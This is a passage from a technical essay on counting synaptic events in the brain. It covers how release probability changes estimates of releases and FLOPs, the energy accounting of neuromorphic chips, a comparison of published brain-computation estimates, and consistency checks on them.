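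A computer has to do other work even when releases fail. If the 10,000 contacts were spread evenly over 100 processors, each would handle 100 contacts, and the chance that a given processor had no release would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. The computer would therefore have to send the message about the spike to every processor. Chips also draw power while idle. Oh and Lee cite measurements in which this static power made up 58% to 88% of total power on Loihi 2.

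The human-scale simulation on graphics processors gives a rough upper limit on the time saved by skipping failed releases. It took 118.8 seconds to simulate one second of activity at about 30 spikes per second per neuron and 65 seconds at about 7, so removing about three-quarters of the arrivals cut the running time by only 45%. Skipping failures at *p* = 0.25 would probably save less, because it wouldn't reduce the number of messages between processors, as lower firing rates do.

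### What engineers count as a synaptic operation

Engineers who design spiking networks normally count arrivals. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) defines a synaptic operation as one addition of a weight to the receiving cell's potential, triggered by an incoming spike. *SPEAR* (2025) gives the usual formula:

synaptic operations = sum over neurons of (spikes fired × outgoing connections)

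Neither includes a release probability. The synapses in such networks are normally reliable, so arrivals and releases are the same events, and the definition doesn't specify which to count on a chip where they differ. *SINRL* (2025) uses the same count for event-driven chips, but for other hardware it counts every connection at every time-step, whether or not a spike arrives. The same network can therefore have very different numbers of "synaptic operations" on two machines.

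Most papers then convert the count into energy at 0.9 picojoules per operation, which is what an addition uses on an older type of chip. In a survey of 17 papers from 2023 to 2026, Oh and Lee found that 13 did this or something close to it, and none reported a measurement on a neuromorphic chip. They estimate that three published networks would use 30 to 78 times their reported energy if they ran on Loihi 2, or 10 to 26 times under the most favourable assumptions. Most of the difference comes from reading weights.

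Figures for whole chips are higher than 0.9 picojoules. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) lists 1.5 picojoules per synaptic operation for the Tianjic chip, 5.5 for Darwin3, 23.6 for the first Loihi and 26 for IBM's TrueNorth.

People also use this unit to compare chips with brains. *More than MACs* (2025) multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.7 spikes per second, divides by 20 watts, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. At *p* = 0.3, that gives 1.05 to 10.5 trillion releases per second per watt. The first range is the one to compare with a chip's rating, because both count every arrival. Counting releases for the brain but arrivals for the chip would lower the brain's apparent efficiency by 70%.

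### Chips with random synapses

Some chips already have synapses that drop spikes at random. Neftci and colleagues list at least four such designs by 2015, including TrueNorth. The chips' designers mostly wanted finer weights. A synapse that stores only a 0 or a 1 can approximate a weight of 0.3 by transmitting 30% of spikes, if the network depends on average rates. Neftci and colleagues expect a failure on such a chip to need very little work, because the circuits after the synapse can stay idle. They did not measure this work, and the chip still has to generate the random bits.

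Generating those random bits may take up much of the circuit's area. According to *An Open-Source LFSR-Based Stochastic Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron in SkyWater 130 nm* (2026), the random source largely determines both the accuracy and the area of circuits that compute with random bit streams. *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020) used random routing of spikes on TrueNorth and Loihi, and suggests that the limited precision of the chips' random number generators explains some of the error in its results. Precision should matter less for imitating cortex, because an eight-bit generator can set *p* to within 0.002, far finer than anyone can measure it in living tissue.

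A device that fluctuates by itself would remove the need to calculate random numbers. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits leveraging AI-Enhanced Codesign for Random Number Generation* (2022) proposes using such devices because neuromorphic chips had only a modest ability to generate random numbers. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) reviews candidates, including tiny magnetic junctions whose resistance jumps up and down by itself. It also describes devices that store a weight in the synapse itself, so the chip doesn't have to fetch it. A chip that combined the two could handle a failure much as a nerve terminal does, and the main work left would be carrying the spike to the synapse.

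## Working out the totals and checking them

Nearly all measurements of release probability come from the cerebral cortex, so a total that uses them is safest when it covers only the cortex.

### A tally for the human cortex

Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020), in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, estimate that each neuron's axon makes about 7,500 contacts, a figure they take from a book by Braitenberg and Schüz, who worked mainly on mice. Multiplying it by the 1.634 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the human cortex gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ contacts. Lennie's densities imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴. These two totals can serve as the low and high cases, with 2 × 10¹⁴ about midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The true total could be below the low case, because a number from mice may be too high for people. UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons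 have fewer synapses than mice* describes a comparison of visual cortex that found this difference between primates and mice.

Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives the low and high firing rates, and 0.3 is a reasonable middle value. The earlier range of 0.2 to 0.5 applies to *p*, with 0.3 as the middle value. Using that range assumes that bursts and differences between neurons don't move the spike-weighted average of *p* far from its average over contacts.

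The FLOPs per arrival can be 1, 10 or 100, which covers Carlsmith's range. The middle value is close to the 12 FLOPs in the earlier example of a simulator that reproduces individual releases.

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, and failures don't affect that work. Carlsmith cites figures from Izhikevich (2004) for two kinds of model. Integrate-and-fire models, which track little more than a cell's voltage, take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOPs per second for each neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks ion channels, takes about a million. The table uses these three values.

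| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Arrivals per second** | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Spike-weighted *p* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Releases per second** | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| FLOPs per arrival | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOPs per second at synapses | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
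| FLOPs per second for firing | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| **Total FLOPs per second** | 9.4 × 10¹³ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ |

The FLOPs at synapses are calculated from the arrivals, not the releases, because most simulators do arithmetic for every arrival. Multiplying the middle case's releases by 10 FLOPs instead would give 1.8 × 10¹⁴ at synapses and 3.9 × 10¹⁴ in total. The synaptic part would be too low by a factor of 3.3, but the total only by a factor of 2.1, since the work of deciding when neurons fire stays the same. In the low case, that work makes up 87% of the total, so whether failures are counted makes little difference to the total. None of these totals includes learning.

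Each input to the high case is defensible, but the combination is probably impossible. Lennie's energy budget allows at most 4.6 × 10¹³ releases per second in the cortex, or about three times that with the highest glucose consumption in the literature. The high case exceeds both limits. With its number of contacts and firing rate, even the higher limit would allow a *p* of only about 0.42, with no energy left for carrying the spikes. Carlsmith suggests in a note that the energy supply might rule out some combinations of synapse number and firing rate, and the same check should include *p*.

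### Releases across Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's own range for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. The next table converts this range to releases and includes *p* = 0.1 in case the true average lies below the range for cortical contacts.

| Arrivals per second | Releases, *p* = 0.1 | Releases, *p* = 0.25 | Releases, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
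| 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

From the smallest entry to the largest, releases vary 500-fold. Arrivals account for a factor of 100 and *p* for a factor of 5.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from *p*

Comparing ranges in this way exaggerates the effect of *p*, because independent errors partly cancel. A better measure is the share of the variance that each input contributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

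log total = log contacts + log rate + log *p* + log FLOPs per event

If the inputs are independent, their variances add. Suppose also that each input is log-uniform, meaning that every value in its range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. An input whose highest value is *R* times its lowest then contributes

variance = (log₁₀ *R*)² / 12

Take a total that counts releases and charges a fixed number of FLOPs for each. If the number of synapses and the firing rate each span a factor of 10, the FLOPs per event a factor of 100 and *p* a factor of 5, the shares are:

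| Input | *R* | (log₁₀ *R*)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10 | 1 | 15% |
| Firing rate | 10 | 1 | 15% |
| FLOPs per event | 100 | 4 | 62% |
| *p* | 5 | 0.49 | 8% |

Leaving out the release probability, *p*, would barely change the spread of the total, since one standard deviation is a factor of 5.4 with *p* and 5.1 without it. Better measurements of *p* would therefore do little to narrow an estimate in FLOPs. But the middle of *p*'s range, from 0.1 to 0.5, is 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, so counting every arrival as a release would raise the typical total by a factor of 4.5, or nearly one standard deviation.

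In a plain count of releases, which leaves out FLOPs, *p* accounts for a larger share of the variance, 20% with the same ranges for the other inputs. With the narrower ranges in the cortical tally, the firing rate accounts for 74%, the number of contacts 14% and *p* 12%. Just under two-thirds of the possible combinations would give between 9 × 10¹² and 4.3 × 10¹³ releases per second, which is much narrower than the range between the low and high cases. Measuring the average firing rate of human cortical neurons would improve the release count most.

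None of these shares hold if the firing rate comes from an energy budget, because the rate then depends on *p*.

### Published estimates in the same units

Carlsmith's review collects most published totals, in mixed units. Sarpeshkar (2010) multiplies 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes per second. His total of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, which he gives as a lower bound, includes learning and firing decisions and works out at 50 FLOPs per arrival. In a 1997 estimate, he assumed that "each synapse is always operational", which, read literally, sets *p* to 1. Estimators rarely state this assumption.

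Martins and colleagues (2012) estimated rates separately for different types of neuron in different regions, which is closer to the exact method of multiplying each neuron's rate by its own number of contacts. They got 4.31 × 10¹⁵ "synaptic-processed" spikes per second, give or take 20%. Tegmark (2017) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and one spike per second.

AI Impacts borrows its unit from a supercomputer test that measures how many connections a computer follows per second while searching a large random network. It treats synapses as the connections and estimates that the brain follows 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Counting spike arrivals seems the right match, since the search checks each connection even when it leads somewhere already visited. AI Impacts then multiplies its figure by the 500 to 600 FLOPs that supercomputers perform for each connection followed,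 and gets about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. Counting releases instead would divide both estimates by four at *p* = 0.25.

Kurzweil (2005) instead counts the spikes that could arrive if every neuron fired as fast as possible. He allows each of 10¹⁴ connections one "transaction" every five milliseconds, the time a neuron needs to reset. Multiplying his total by *p* would therefore not give the number of releases in a real brain.

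Georgiev and colleagues explicitly assume a release probability of *p* = 0.25 and at most one vesicle per contact, so each spike releases 1,875 vesicles. Their rate of 9.6 spikes per second is the highest average that their energy budget allows, not a measured rate, so their row in the table is a maximum. The most recent row is from *More than MACs* (2025).

The table converts every estimate at *p* = 0.25, the value Georgiev and colleagues chose. The working value of 0.3 would give a fifth more releases.

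| Estimate | Covers | Event counted | Arrivals per second | Releases per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | Brain | Arrivals | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Martins and colleagues (2012) | Brain | Arrivals | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tegmark (2017) | Brain | Arrivals | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI Impacts | Brain | Arrivals | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith | Brain | Arrivals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹² to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
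| Georgiev and colleagues | Cortex | Releases | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| *More than MACs* (2025) | Brain | Arrivals | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Brain | Possible arrivals | At most 2 × 10¹⁶ | No conversion |

Most of the spread in estimated arrivals comes from differences in firing rate, and none comes from differences in *p*. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, Georgiev and colleagues' estimate of arrivals would fall to 2 × 10¹³.

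The release column can also be used to check a total against the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith gives a rough maximum of 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second for the whole brain, and Attwell and Laughlin estimate that each vesicle released uses 164,000. The brain could therefore support at most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ releases per second, even if it used energy for nothing else. At *p* = 0.25, the total from Martins and colleagues implies nearly nine-tenths of that maximum, which leaves only about a tenth of the energy for everything else, including spikes and resting voltages. Their arrival count is very probably too high, unless *p* or the energy per vesicle is much lower than these figures.

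One recent figure can't go in the table because it isn't a count of synaptic events. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), which develops a speculative quantum theory of the brain, quotes an estimate of about 1,000 operations per second per neuron for ordinary electrical signalling. For 86 billion neurons, that is 8.6 × 10¹³ operations per second. This total happens to fall within Carlsmith's range of arrivals, but operations and arrivals are different quantities, so it would be a mistake to multiply the figure by *p*.

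### The balance check

Some errors show up without any new data. Every release has one sending neuron and one receiving neuron. In a closed network, where no signals enter or leave, the total number of releases sent each second must therefore equal the total received. Dividing both by the total number of spikes gives

releases sent per spike = releases received per spike

The left side is the average number of contacts on an axon multiplied by *p*, if busy and quiet neurons have the same average number of contacts and the same *p*. The right side is the average number of inputs a neuron receives for each spike it fires. People making these estimates often take the two values from different literatures, so they may not match.

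The average number of releases per spike has to be calculated as total releases divided by total spikes. Suppose a network has two equal groups of neurons, and each neuron fires four times per second in one group and once per second in the other. Every spike causes 1,000 releases, half onto neurons in each group. For every pair of neurons, one from each group, there are five spikes and 5,000 releases per second, and each neuron receives 2,500 of those releases. The fast neuron therefore receives 625 releases for each spike it fires, and the slow one receives 2,500. The plain average of those two numbers is 1,563, which doesn't match the 1,000 releases each spike causes. Dividing the 5,000 releases by the five spikes gives the correct average of 1,000.

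*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) uses a version of this argument that leaves out failures. If a neuron has *n* excitatory inputs and fires at the same average rate as they do, each input fires once, on average, between consecutive spikes of the neuron. The neuron therefore receives an average of *n* activations for each spike it fires, whatever the rate. The paper uses *n* = 5,000 for a rat cortical neuron.

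This count includes arrivals that release nothing, which affects Levy and colleagues' conclusion. They divide the 16 millivolts between rest and threshold by the number of activations. With 5,000 activations, the average contribution is 3.2 microvolts, slightly less than the 3.8-microvolt fluctuation that heat alone causes in the cell's voltage. They consider this match remarkable because it suggests that synaptic signals are about as small as physics allows. At a release probability of *p* = 0.25, only 1,250 of the 5,000 arrivals would release anything, and the average release would contribute 12.8 microvolts, more than three times the thermal fluctuation.

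### Two sets of numbers put to the test

The figures from Georgiev and colleagues don't balance. Each spike triggers 1,875 releases, but they calculate that a neuron needs only 578 excitatory inputs to fire. They start from evidence that about 140 inputs are enough without inhibition. Overcoming inhibition raises the requirement to 315 in layer 2/3 and 840 in layer 5, and 578 is the average of the two. If the cortex were a closed system and all its neurons were alike, each neuron would receive 1,875 inputs for every spike it fired, 3.2 times what it needs.

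They remark that projection neurons, which send their axons to distant areas, can have most of their targets outside the cortex. For this to explain the whole gap, 69% of all releases from cortical neurons would have to land outside the cortex. The share would have to be even higher if we included the inputs that the cortex receives from elsewhere, such as the thalamus. Inhibitory neurons explain part of the difference. Georgiev and colleagues say that pyramidal cells make up over 70% of cortical neurons. If only 70% of spikes cause excitatory releases, the average neuron receives about 1,310 of these releases per spike, which is still more than twice 578.

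A likelier explanation is that a neuron receives more inputs between spikes than it needs at the moment it fires. At 9.6 spikes per second, the average interval between spikes is 104 milliseconds, and the effects of early inputs fade before the next spike. If 1,875 inputs were spread evenly over that interval, 578 would arrive in the last 32 milliseconds. Both numbers can therefore be right, but only if 578 is the number of inputs needed within a short time, not the total received between spikes.

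The published energy budget counts 1,875 vesicles sent per spike but responses to only 578. It also counts the recycling of those 578 vesicles a second time, on the receiving side. If the cortex is closed and each neuron receives 1,875 inputs per spike, counting every response, and each vesicle's recycling once, raises the energy of a spike from 3.6 × 10⁸ to 5.3 × 10⁸ ATP. The maximum rate then falls from 9.6 to 6.6 spikes per second, and the releases from 2.9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.0 × 10¹⁴ per second. If neurons instead sent only 578 releases per spike, they could fire about 11 times per second, but releases would fall further, to 1.0 × 10¹⁴ per second.

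Levy and Calvert's numbers fit this check better. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives two predictions of the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron, 2,500 and 2,000. In a closed network, each spike must cause as many releases as are needed to produce a spike. At *p* = 0.25, this requires 10,000 or 8,000 contacts per axon. With 7,500 contacts, *p* would have to be 0.33 or 0.27, both close to 0.25. With Lennie's 17,500 contacts, it would have to be 0.14 or 0.11, below the range for cortical contacts. If the predictions are right, the check therefore supports a contact number nearer 7,500, but it doesn't distinguish between the predictions, since both fit a plausible *p*. Both predictions come from a theory of energy-efficient computation, not from counting the inputs to living cells.

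They also give a release count that doesn't depend on a contact number or *p*. With 1.634 × 10¹⁰ cortical neurons firing 0.3 times per second, 2,000 to 2,500 releases per spike give 1.0 to 1.2 × 10¹³ releases per second. The middle case of the cortical tally has 1.8 × 10¹³, or about 3,700 releases per spike, which is somewhat high but within the uncertainty. The low case has about 1,500 per spike. The high case has about 10,000, at least four times either prediction, which is a second reason to reject it.

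### Errors to look for

- **Discounting twice.** Levy and Calvert's 2,500 transmissions already exclude failures, so multiplying them by *p* = 0.25 would wrongly leave 625. The 5,000 activations of Levy, Berger and Fleidervish do include failures and need the discount. In a finished tally, releases divided by arrivals should equal *p*. If *p* is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.09, someone has applied it twice.

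- **Mixing units.** Freitas (1996), whom Carlsmith quotes, multiplies neurons, synapses and firing rate to get 10¹⁴ bits per second. He then divides by 64, because large computers used 64-bit words, and calls the result about a trillion FLOPs per second. This makes 64 spike arrivals equal to one FLOP, with no argument that one addition could do the work of 64 synapses. Georgiev and colleagues reach 1.2 × 10²¹ "elementary logical operations" per second, about four million for each release. That figure is the cortex's power for spiking divided by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, so it can't be compared with a count of synaptic events.

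- **Mixing areas or anatomical units.** Sarpeshkar's 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses belonged to the cortex in his 1997 estimate and to the brain as a whole in 2010. A firing rate, a number of synapses and a *p* should all describe the same tissue, and *p* should be per contact if the tally counts contacts.

- **Applying cortical *p* to the cerebellum.** More than four-fifths of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex, most of them in the cerebellum. If 85% of the contacts from granule cells to Purkinje cells there release nothing, as Howarth and colleagues assume, the average *p* for these contacts can't exceed 0.15. Suppose such contacts receive 30% of the brain's spike arrivals and have an average *p* of 0.1, while the rest have 0.3. The average for the brain is then 0.24, and using 0.3 throughout would overstate releases by a quarter.
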